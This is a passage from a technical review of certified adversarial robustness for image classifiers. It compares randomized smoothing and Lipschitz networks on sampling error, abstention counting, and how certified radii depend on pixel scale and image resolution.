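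They checked the rule on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5. The measured loss, averaged over radii, stayed below the predicted limit. However, their own histograms show that most images have a p_A close to 1, so the assumption of an even spread does not hold. Averaging over radii can also hide a large loss at a single radius. Past the cap, all certified accuracy is lost, whatever the value of z_α/√n.

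Multiplying the slope of the certified accuracy curve by the amount that sampling shortens the radius gives an estimate of the accuracy lost at each radius. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25, the curve falls by about 70 percentage points per unit of radius. With 100,000 noisy copies of each input, sampling shortens true radii slightly above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 by about 0.004, 0.007 and 0.023 respectively, so the losses are about 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 points. Sampling therefore has little effect on the published 61% at r = 0.25 and 42% at r = 0.5, and somewhat more on the 25% at r = 0.75.

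### Smoothing without sampling

For a few kinds of base classifier, researchers can compute p_A exactly and so measure the loss from sampling directly. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) does this with decision stumps. A stump compares one input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, with a threshold and returns one of two numbers. An ensemble averages the outputs of many stumps and picks one of two classes, depending on whether the average exceeds 0.5.

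The noise is independent across pixels, so Horváth and colleagues grouped the stumps by pixel and calculated the probability of each group's possible outputs from the normal distribution. They then added the groups one at a time, keeping a table of the probability of every possible running total. To keep this table small, they rounded the stumps' outputs to a grid of 100 values. The final table gives the exact p_A for the rounded ensemble, so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is a deterministic certificate.

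They certified the same ensembles both exactly and by sampling, on the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 5 in MNIST. These are the certified accuracies, in per cent, for ℓ2 radii with σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.8 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
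| 10,000 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exact | 96.0 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 12.3 |

With 100,000 copies, sampling lowers certified accuracy by at most 0.9 points up to r = 1.5. At r = 2.0, just past the cap of 1.91, it removes all 65.3 points. In every row of the table, certified accuracy drops to zero exactly where the formula for the cap predicts. With 10,000 copies, the loss at r = 1.5 is 4.0 points, which is more than the 3.1 that Seferis and colleagues' rule allows, even though this radius is below the cap.

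Ensembles of the same kind with σ = 0.25 have an exact certified accuracy of 89.0% at r = 1.0. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier scores zero at this noise level and radius, and the stumps would have too if they had been certified using 100,000 copies. The CIFAR-10 classifier's true certified accuracy at r = 1.0 must be far below 89%, since it certifies only 25% of images at r = 0.75, but the published table doesn't give the true value.

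With σ = 0.25, the exact certified accuracy is 82.8% at r = 1.5 but zero at r = 2.0, probably because of rounding. A radius of 2.0 is 8σ, which requires p_A to be within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 1, and double-precision numbers can barely represent such a value.

The loss from sampling also depends on the type of noise. Horváth and colleagues repeated the comparison for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the input values), using noise spread evenly between −4 and 4. The certified radius is then 8(p_A − ½), which grows linearly to a maximum of 4, whereas σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. A small error in p_A therefore has a small effect at every radius. At r = 3.5, certified accuracy was 74.6% with 100,000 copies and 75.1% when computed exactly.

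Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, removed sampling in a different way. In a patch attack, the attacker can change every pixel inside a small square. Their base classifier takes one vertical band of the image as input, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label over all bands. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so there are 32 bands, including those that wrap around the edge, and 32 passes through the network give the exact vote. Earlier smoothing defences against attacks on scattered pixels needed 10,000 to 100,000 passes.

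The certificate counts how many votes a patch could change. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches at most 8 of them. Each affected band can move one vote from the top class to the runner-up, so the patch cannot change the prediction if the top class leads by more than 16 votes. On CIFAR-10, exact voting had a certified accuracy of 57.36%, and a sampled version of the defence had 50.38%, each with its best band width.

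Sampling error probably explains little of this 7-point gap. With 32 bands, the possible values of a class's probability are 3.1 percentage points apart, while a bound from 10,000 copies is typically only about 1 point too low. The sampled version also used CERTIFY's stricter test, which assigns all the remaining votes to a single rival. That test requires more than 24 of the 32 votes when the bands are 4 pixels wide. An image with 21 votes for "cat", 4 for "dog" and the rest scattered over other classes fails it, even though "cat" leads by 17 votes and the prediction is safe.

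### Tighter bounds from the same sample

A sampled certificate can avoid that strict test by bounding every class separately. For ten classes, the certifier computes a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for each of the other nine, each with failure probability α/10. The chance that any of the ten is wrong is then at most α, so the guarantee stays valid. If the cat image's other votes split evenly between "dog" and "fox", its radius with 100,000 copies rises from 0.316 to 0.360. Levine and Feizi note that the error grows with the number of classes. The cap on the radius falls slightly, to 3.74σ, because a class with no votes still has an upper bound of about 9 in 100,000.

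A second improvement is to randomize the interval. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error probability of the Clopper–Pearson bound is usually below α, and a randomized interval uses up the difference. In the standard construction, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and includes only a fraction U of the probability of the exact count observed. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, developed a randomized Clopper–Pearson interval for smoothing and showed that its certificates are strictly stronger than those from the non-randomized interval.

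The guarantee holds as long as the program draws U once and keeps it. With 100,000 copies, the gain is small. For a unanimous vote and U = ½, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

### Stopping after looking at the votes

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that the user fixes n before seeing any votes. If the user instead draws 100 copies, checks whether the radius is large enough, and draws more only if it is not, each additional check increases the chance that a lucky count produces a false certificate.

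For an image whose p_A lies just below the value that a target radius requires, one check at a fixed n gives a false certificate with probability of up to 0.1%. Checking at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies raises this to as much as 0.4%. Checking after every copy from the 100th to the 100,000th raises it to roughly 3%, by a normal approximation. If sampling never ends, the lower bound is certain to exceed p_A at some point. The same error arises when a researcher increases n only for images that narrowly failed, or reruns CERTIFY on failed images and keeps the better result.

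A program can safely base some decisions on the votes. It can give up on an image that looks unlikely to be certified, because this only removes certificates. It can also use a pilot batch to choose n if it computes the final bound from fresh copies. If it plans four checks, it can run each at α/4. This lowers the cat image's radius at 100,000 copies only from 0.3162 to 0.3157, because α has so little effect.

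Seferis and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses a small sample to predict how much the radius would grow with a larger one, but they give no correction for repeated checks. A user can safely abandon an image based on this rule, but needs one of the corrections above to stop early and issue a certificate, or to pool the old and new copies after deciding to continue.

A sequential test is valid at every stopping point. One way to build such a test is to keep a score, as if betting on each vote. For the cat image and a target of r = 0.25, the required p_A is 0.841. The score starts at 1. Each "cat" vote multiplies it by 1.070, and each other vote multiplies it by 0.630. If p_A were 0.841, these factors would leave the score unchanged on average, and a smaller p_A would shrink it. In either case, the score has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the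 sampling continues. The program can therefore certify the image at α = 0.001 as soon as the score reaches 1,000.

With p_A = 0.9, this takes about 480 copies on average. The factors in this example suit that value of p_A, which one can estimate from a pilot batch. An image with p_A = 0.845, just above the threshold, would need about 140,000 copies even with the best factors, so the saving comes from the many images that are far from the threshold. The result is a yes or no at one radius.

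Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample counts at once with probability 1 − α. They give the same statistical guarantee as the standard method, and Voráček proves that the number of copies they need is optimal for deciding whether an image is robust at a given radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) timed Voráček's method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. It took 1.2 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 for standard sampling, and certified accuracy at r = 0.5 was 40.9%, compared with 41.4%.

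### Sampling from an approximation

Lin and colleagues' own method is faster still, at 0.7 seconds per image, but it lacks the guarantee. It approximates most of the network by a linear function near the input, so that Gaussian noise on the pixels becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores. It then replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is easy to sample from. The program draws 100,000 sets of class probabilities from this distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies of the image, counts how often "cat" has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

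The bound accounts for chance in those draws, but not for the difference between the approximation and the network. The theorem that Lin and colleagues offer in support does not account for that difference either. It bounds the error of the last step, from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, when the noise in the scores is small, but it leaves out the error of the linear approximation. Its error bound also includes a constant that the method never computes or subtracts from p_A.

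Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the error is very large. They tested networks trained without noise, which usually fail on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at r = 0 was 8.4% with standard sampling and 85.4% with their method. Both methods require p_A to be above ½, and standard sampling with 100,000 copies misses very few images that truly meet this requirement. If both figures describe the same network, the new method's bound on p_A is therefore too high for about three quarters of the test images. At r = 1.0, standard sampling certified none of the images and the new method certified 75.2%. The new method's results, like the radii that Bhardwaj and colleagues' surrogate networks predict, are estimates without a valid failure probability, so they do not belong in a table with sampled or deterministic certificates.

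## Abstentions and unknown results

A certifier returns no certificate for some images. CERTIFY can abstain, a bound-propagation verifier can return "unknown", and a Lipschitz network's margin can be too small to certify the chosen radius. All of these outcomes lower certified accuracy, but only CERTIFY's abstentions also leave the image without a label. Reported accuracies therefore depend on how researchers count images without a certificate.

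### Why a certificate can be missing

CERTIFY abstains when its lower bound on p_A is ½ or less. Sometimes this happens because the sample is too small. At α = 0.001, an even chance of getting a lower bound above ½ requires about 1,000 noisy copies if p_A is 0.55, about 24,000 if p_A is 0.51, and about 2.4 million if p_A is 0.501.

When p_A is below ½, a larger sample does not help. Suppose the base classifier labels 45% of an image's noisy copies "cat" and gives no other label to more than 20%. The smoothed classifier g returns "cat", the most common class. But CERTIFY counts the remaining 55% as a single rival class, which would beat "cat". As the sample grows, the lower bound on p_A approaches 0.45, so CERTIFY still abstains.

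The image does have a certifiable radius. With σ = 0.25, the fuller formula, which uses the runner-up's own probability, gives

(0.25/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)) = 0.09.

A certifier that bounds every class separately could certify nearly all of this with 100,000 copies (0.086). The loss can be larger at high noise levels. With ten classes, an image whose top class has just under half the votes can have a radius of up to 0.80σ by the fuller formula, or 0.80 at σ = 1.00, but CERTIFY still abstains.

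When a deterministic certifier fails to certify an input, the network still labels it, whereas randomized smoothing returns no label when it abstains. In the earlier example, the 1-Lipschitz network labels the cat image "cat" but has no certificate at r = 0.28, and running it again changes nothing. A verifier's "unknown" also leaves the network's label in place. Extra time may resolve an "unknown" if a complete verifier has reached its time limit, but not if an incomplete verifier's bounds are too loose.

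### How PREDICT decides whether to answer

Cohen and colleagues designed PREDICT for users who want the smoothed classifier's label but no radius. It works in three steps:

1. Draw n noisy copies and count the base classifier's votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes and ignore all the others.
3. Test whether the split between these two could plausibly be a tie. If the test's p-value is at most α, return the leader. Otherwise, abstain.

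In a true tie, each vote for one of the two classes would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed votes, in either direction. PREDICT picks the leader after seeing the votes, so it needs a two-sided test but no separate batch for guessing the top class. With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the same class as g.

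If 100 copies of the ambiguous image give 45 votes for "cat" and 20 for "dog", the p-value is 0.0026, and PREDICT abstains at α = 0.001. With 1,000 copies and the same shares, the votes are 450 to 200, the p-value is practically zero, and PREDICT returns "cat". CERTIFY would abstain on this image even with a million copies, because it tests whether the probability of "cat" is above one half, whereas PREDICT tests whether "cat" is more likely than "dog".

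When only two classes receive votes, PREDICT at α = 0.001 needs the leader to have 67% of 100 votes, 55.3% of 1,000 or 51.7% of 10,000. It should therefore abstain less often as n grows, and Cohen and colleagues found this on ImageNet with σ = 0.25. The figures are percentages of test images:

| Noisy copies | Right label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
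| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 |

(A sentence in their appendix gives 4% abstentions for 10,000 copies, but their table and main text both give 1%.)

To check PREDICT's answers against the smoothed classifier g, Cohen and colleagues took the most common class among 100,000 noisy copies of each image as g's label. PREDICT returned a different label for 0% of images, to the nearest per cent. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 4 became right answers and 7 became wrong ones. PREDICT thus abstains mostly on images that g gets wrong. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a user loses little accuracy by using only 100 copies, which takes 0.15 seconds per image instead of the 15 seconds needed for 10,000.

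### Three ways to count an abstention

Researchers can count an abstention as an error, drop the image from the test set, or force a label by returning whichever class has the most votes. Ten invented test images, each with 100,000 noisy copies, show how much the choice matters:

| Images | Leading class | Leader's votes | Runner-up's votes | CERTIFY | PREDICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | 90% | 10% | right | right |
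| 1 | right | 45% | 20% | abstains | right |
| 1 | right | 50.4% | 49.6% | abstains | abstains |
| 1 | wrong | 40% | 30% | abstains | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | 80% | 20% | wrong | wrong |

The same votes give five different accuracies:

| Rule | CERTIFY | PREDICT |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention counts as an error | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Abstention leaves the denominator | 6/7 = 86% | 7/9 = 78% |
| Forced vote | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |

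Cohen and colleagues count abstentions as errors in their certified accuracies. Of the three rules, only this one keeps certified accuracy a lower bound on accuracy under attack. With σ = 0.25, the six images whose top class gets 90% of the votes have a certified radius of 0.316, so certified accuracy at r = 0.25 is 60%. Dropping the abstentions would raise it to 86%. But g labels only 80% of the images correctly without an attack, so 86% cannot be a lower bound.

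Dropping abstentions also favors certifiers that do less computation. On the ImageNet figures, PREDICT's accuracy becomes 65/88 = 74% with 100 copies, 68/96 = 71% with 1,000 and 69/99 = 70% with 10,000. The reported accuracy falls with more copies, although PREDICT labels more images correctly. This accuracy can still be useful when a person handles the abstentions, if the share of images answered appears next to it.

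A forced vote comes closest to the accuracy of g, which returns the most common class and abstains only in an exact tie. The published ImageNet figures give only a range for the forced vote's accuracy. With 10,000 copies, it is between 69%, if the forced label is wrong on every abstained image, and 70%, if it is right on all of them. With 100 copies, the range is 65% to 77%. A forced vote has no failure probability attached, so it can be used to estimate clean accuracy but not as a certificate.

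### Smoothed accuracy at radius zero

Certified accuracy at r = 0 can be lower than the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier g, although Cohen and colleagues write that the two are the same. CERTIFY abstains on images that g labels correctly with less than half of the votes, and there are many such images at high noise levels.

The clearest evidence comes from *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), which is separate from their paper on decision stumps. It combines a smoothed classifier with a more accurate network that has no certificates. A selector sends an image to the smoothed classifier if the base network's class probabilities are concentrated enough, as set by a threshold. The highest threshold is the loosest and sends every image to the smoothed classifier, so the results there describe ordinary smoothing.

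At that threshold, a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 1.00 had a "natural accuracy" of 56.4% and a certified accuracy of 46.8% at r = 0. The natural accuracy comes from PREDICT with 100,000 copies, the same number as CERTIFY. PREDICT can abstain, so a forced vote could only give a higher accuracy. The difference is probably small, because with 100,000 copies PREDICT abstains only on very close votes.

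The 9.6-point gap corresponds to 48 of the 500 test images. CERTIFY may have missed a few because it picked the wrong class from its first 100 copies, or because p_A was barely above ½. On most of the 48, the right class must have led with less than half of the votes. CERTIFY assumes that the remaining votes go mainly to a single rival, but on roughly one image in ten they were split among several classes.

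The gap depends on the noise level and the training method. The table lists natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy at r = 0, in per cent, for classifiers that Horváth and colleagues tested on 500 images from each dataset. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. SmoothAdv also adds adversarial perturbations, and Consistency penalizes the network for treating noisy copies of one image differently.

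| Dataset and training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 77.8 / 75.4 | 70.4 / 65.0 | 56.4 / 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 74.2 / 73.4 | 58.6 / 57.0 | 47.6 / 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 76.0 / 75.2 | 65.8 / 64.6 | 46.4 / 43.8 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 68.8 / 66.8 | 59.8 / 57.2 | 47.4 / 43.6 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 64.4 / 64.0 | 55.6 / 55.0 | 39.8 / 39.2 |
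| ImageNet, Consistency | 63.8 / 63.2 | 57.2 / 55.4 | 45.0 / 43.2 |

Gaussian training has the largest gap in every column, probably because the other two methods train the network to give all noisy copies of an image the same label. The counting rule can therefore change how two smoothed classifiers compare. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.00, Gaussian training's natural accuracy is 8.8 points higher than SmoothAdv's, but its certified accuracy at r = 0 is only 1.4 points higher.

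Counting abstentions as errors matters even more in comparisons with deterministic methods, whose accuracy at r = 0 includes every correct label, however small its lead. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 has 77% certified accuracy at r = 0, while Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network has 85.0%. Horváth and colleagues tested the same kind of smoothed classifier and found a 2.4-point gap between its two accuracies. Adding this gap to the 77% gives about 79%, so CERTIFY's abstentions account for roughly a third of the Lipschitz network's 8-point lead.

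The combined system mixes the two conventions. If the selector sends an image to the unprotected network, that network's label counts at r = 0 without a majority vote. At the lowest threshold, the selector sends every image to the unprotected network, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.0% at r = 0 and zero at r = 0.25. Only certified accuracy at a positive radius shows that a classifier has any robustness.

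### Missing certificates in deterministic methods

Lipschitz networks and networks checked by a verifier return the highest-scoring class for every input, so their clean accuracy involves no abstentions. Brau and colleagues note that every classifier is trivially robust at r = 0, so missing certificates affect certified accuracy only at positive radii.

Some Lipschitz networks have abstention built in. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class that means "not robust here". The designer fixes a radius ε in advance. The extra class's score is the highest score any rival class could have if a perturbation of size ε raised it as far as possible relative to the top class. If this exceeds the top class's actual score, the network returns "not robust here" instead of a label.

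For the 1-Lipschitz network that gives "cat" 0.81 and "dog" 0.47, a perturbation of size ε can shrink the gap between the two scores by at most √2 · ε. The extra class, "not robust here", therefore scores 0.47 + √2 · ε. With ε = 0.14, this is 0.67, and the network returns "cat". With ε = 0.28, it is 0.87, which exceeds 0.81, and the network returns "not robust here". This is the Lipschitz margin certificate in another form. If the extra class counts as an error, accuracy equals certified accuracy at radius ε. Clean accuracy must be computed from the original classes alone, or the cat image would count as an error there too when ε = 0.28.

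A verifier's certified accuracy counts a timeout as not certified. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 images at one radius. The network mislabels 150 of them. Of the other 850, the verifier certifies 600, finds an adversarial perturbation for 150 and runs out of time on 100. Certified accuracy is 60%. Dropping the timeouts would give 600/900 = 67%, which assumes that the undecided images are about as robust as the rest. They may well be less robust, since verifiers tend to struggle with images close to a decision boundary.

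In this example, the verifier's three possible outcomes show that the true share of images that are correct and robust lies between 60% and 70%, because only the 100 timeouts are in doubt. A reader who sees only the 60% cannot tell whether the network is vulnerable on the other images or the time limit was too short. CERTIFY never returns an adversarial perturbation, so its abstentions and small radii give no upper limit on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy. To get one, a researcher has to attack the classifier separately.

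### Forcing a classifier to abstain

Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified ball. Inside the ball, the smoothed classifier g keeps its label even if the top class's lead over the runner-up is tiny, but PREDICT abstains unless its noise samples show a clear lead. An abstention may be all the attacker wants, for example if each one stops a machine or sends an image to an overworked human reviewer.

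For the earlier cat image, which has a certified radius of 0.316, a perturbation of length 0.30 could lower the probability of "cat" to 0.526. If all the other votes went to "dog", PREDICT with 100 copies would abstain 99.7% of the time. With the same number of copies, it abstained on only 12% of unaltered ImageNet images, so abstention rates on an ordinary test set are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

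As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter certificate that guarantees a minimum lead throughout the ball. They do not work out the formula, but it follows from the same slope argument as the ordinary certificate. Let q be the top-class probability at which PREDICT returns the label at least 99.9% of the time, even if all the other votes go to one rival. The top-class probability stays above q within a radius of

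σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

When q = ½, the formula gives the ordinary certified radius. The table applies it to the cat image, using PREDICT at α = 0.001.

| Copies used by PREDICT | Worst-case abstention rate at distance 0.30 | Required q | Stricter radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 0.51 | 0.31 |

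The stricter certificate shortens every image's radius by the same amount, σΦ⁻¹(q), which shifts the certified accuracy curve to the left. At r = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 has an ordinary certified accuracy of 61%. By linear interpolation between the published points, the stricter certificate would lower this to about 45% for a user who runs PREDICT with 100 copies and to about 56% with 1,000. With 10,000 copies, the loss is less than 2 percentage points. Certified accuracies computed with 100,000 copies can therefore greatly overstate how reliably a deployed system that uses far fewer copies will answer under attack.

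A Lipschitz network with the extra class has the same weakness. The cat image's certified radius is 0.24, and the network returns a label only where the radius is at least ε = 0.14. A perturbation can reduce the certified radius by at most its own length, so the network is guaranteed to return "cat" only within 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. Beyond that distance, an attacker may be able to make it return "not robust here", although "cat" remains the highest-scoring original class up to 0.24. Without the extra class, the network never abstains.

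## Matching the radius within one norm

The same numerical ℓ2 radius can represent different perturbations, depending on the scale of the pixel values and the number of pixels in the image. Researchers working on Lipschitz networks and those working on smoothing also report certified accuracy at different radii, so readers can seldom compare their tables at the same radius.

### Two grids of radii

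Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. Papers on smoothing use radii in steps of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet, so the only radius the two sets share is zero.

The radius 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), in which Wong and colleagues extended a deterministic certifier from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 perturbations. They wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the volume of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, and approximated its radius as √(d/π) · 2/255, where d is the number of input values. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. But each pixel has three color values, so d should be 3,072, which gives 62.5/255, or 0.245. With that correction, the standard Lipschitz radius would nearly match the first step of the smoothing grid.

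Later researchers kept 36/255 as a convention, and 72/255 and 108/255 are two and three times that radius. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Lipschitz network LiResNet and used 36/255 for four datasets with three different image sizes.

Randomized smoothing papers report certified accuracy at a grid of round-number radii. Cohen and colleagues tabulated it up to a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the CIFAR-10 grid to 2.25, where a classifier with σ = 1.00 had a certified accuracy of 8%.

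The Lipschitz grid ends at 0.424, so it omits the large radii that smoothing with high noise can certify. The smoothing grid has no point between 0 and 0.25, so it skips 36/255. The certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 falls from 83% to 60% across that gap. On ImageNet, the gap runs from 0 to 0.5 and contains all three Lipschitz radii.

The choice of grid can even determine whether a table shows certified accuracy falling to zero. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.12 is 0.46. Certified accuracy is therefore zero at 0.5 on the smoothing grid, but a table on the Lipschitz grid would not show this because all three of its radii are below 0.46.

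Researchers also train Lipschitz networks for the radii they plan to report. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) raised the largest training radius from 72/255 to 108/255 to report results at 108/255. For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for 36/255 and for 1, a radius common in smoothing papers. The best network for 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius. The best network for radius 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. A Lipschitz network may therefore do badly at a smoothing radius partly because it was not trained for that radius.

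### Pixel scale

A radius of 0.141 on pixels that run from 0 to 1 becomes 36 on pixels from 0 to 255, and 0.282 on pixels from −1 to 1. These conversions are easy to spot. Standardization causes more confusion. Before training, many researchers subtract the dataset's mean from each color channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean shifts an image and its perturbed copy by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. Dividing by a standard deviation s multiplies the distance by 1/s. If all three channels have the same s, then

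radius in [0, 1] pixels = s × radius in standardized pixels.

With s = 0.225, a standardized radius of 0.5 is only 0.11 in ordinary pixels, which is less than 36/255.

If the channels have different standard deviations, a ball in standardized pixels becomes an ellipsoid in ordinary ones. The radius of the largest ball that fits inside it is the standardized radius times the smallest standard deviation. For the CIFAR-10 values that Cohen and colleagues used (0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010), that factor is 0.1994. If the 1-Lipschitz network that certified the cat image at 0.24 took standardized pixels as input, the radius in ordinary pixels would be 0.24 × 0.1994 = 0.048, and the image would no longer count as certified at 36/255. One can also treat standardization as a first layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.1994, or about 5, and include it in the network's constant.

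For smoothing, the scale of the radius depends on whether the program adds noise before or after standardizing the image. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues added noise to ordinary pixels and made standardization the first layer of the base classifier, so both σ and the radii are in ordinary pixel units. If they had standardized first, noise with σ = 0.25 would have had a standard deviation of about 0.05 in ordinary pixel units, and the radii would have shrunk by the same factor.

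They preprocessed the images when comparing smoothing with earlier certifiers, to match the networks they were testing against. For one of these comparisons, they warn that the CIFAR-10 radii "are not comparable to the radii reported elsewhere in this paper". But according to their description, the preprocessing in that comparison only subtracted 0.5 from each pixel. That leaves distances unchanged, so those radii should be comparable.

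The warning applies better to a plot in the main text, where Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with Wong and colleagues' networks after dividing every pixel by 0.225. A radius of 1 on that plot is 0.225 in ordinary pixel units, and the noise level of 0.6 is 0.135, close to the lowest level in their main experiments. They list the training radii of the three competing networks as 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51, which convert to 9/255, 36/255 and 144/255. A reader who overlooked the scaling would think the second network was trained for a radius above 0.5, when it was trained for 0.141.

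### Resolution

Even on the same pixel scale, a fixed radius allows less change per pixel in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues point out that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Those 1,000 pixels are nearly all of a CIFAR-10 image but only 2% of a 224 × 224 image.

Their Proposition 7 makes this precise by converting a smoothed classifier for k × k images with noise level σ into one for 2k × 2k images with noise level 2σ. The new base classifier replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average and runs the old base classifier on the result. The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation 2σ/√4 = σ, so the old base classifier receives noisy images with the same distribution as before and returns each class with the same probability. The prediction and p_A therefore stay the same, but the certified radius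 doubles from σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to 2σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the smoothed cat image, the radius would rise from 0.316 to 0.632.

The same factor holds for a Lipschitz network. If a perturbation changes the four values in a block by a, b, c and d, their average changes by (a + b + c + d)/4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this change is at most (a² + b² + c² + d²)/4. Summing over all blocks shows that averaging reduces the perturbation's squared length to at most a quarter and its length to at most half, so the averaging layer has a Lipschitz constant of ½. Adding this layer in front of an L-Lipschitz network gives a combined Lipschitz bound of L/2. The scores and the margin stay the same, so the certified radius doubles, from 0.24 to 0.48 for the cat image.

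Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels reduces a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 and multiplies the radius by 7. The table compares a radius of 36/255 at the three input sizes that Hu, Zou and colleagues used. The third column gives the change per color value when the perturbation is spread evenly over the image. The last column gives the radius that allows the same change per value as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10.

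| Dataset | Input size | Change per value at 36/255 | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 0.65 levels | 36/255 (0.14) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 0.32 levels | 72/255 (0.28) |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 0.09 levels | 252/255 (0.99) |

By this measure, the radius of 1 used in smoothing papers on ImageNet is about as demanding as the 36/255 used in Lipschitz papers on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results are therefore better compared with its 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 than with its 41.2% at 36/255.

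Resolution may also partly explain why certified accuracy is sometimes higher on a dataset with more classes. At a radius of 36/255, Hu, Zou and colleagues certified 35.0% of images on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 30.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. At a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% on ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Other differences contribute too, such as the size of LiResNet, which had 86 million parameters on ImageNet and 49 million on Tiny-ImageNet.

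The scaling argument applies to two versions of the same images, so it does not convert a published CIFAR-10 result into an ImageNet result, where the images and classes differ. If the small images are block averages of the large ones, any certified accuracy achieved on the small images at radius r can also be achieved on the large images at 2r. A classifier that also uses the fine detail in the large images might do better.

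The leading ImageNet results for randomized smoothing and deterministic certification mostly use similar resolutions. LiResNet and the ResNet-50 from Cohen and colleagues both take 224 × 224 images. LipNeXt probably does too, because its training followed the recipe for LiResNet's successor.

It is harder to tell which image size the radius applies to in smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, because two networks process each noisy copy. The denoiser, an image-generating network, removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested this method on ImageNet in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, using a 552-million-parameter denoiser by Dhariwal and Nichol. It works on 256 × 256 images, so they most likely added the noise at that size. A radius of 1.0 at 256 × 256 allows the same change per value as 0.875 at 224 × 224,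 which would give the method a small advantage when its results are listed with the others.

The input size of the second network does not affect the radius. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on 224 × 224 images. Any enlargement happens after the noise is added, so it is part of the base classifier, and the radius still refers to the 32 × 32 image.

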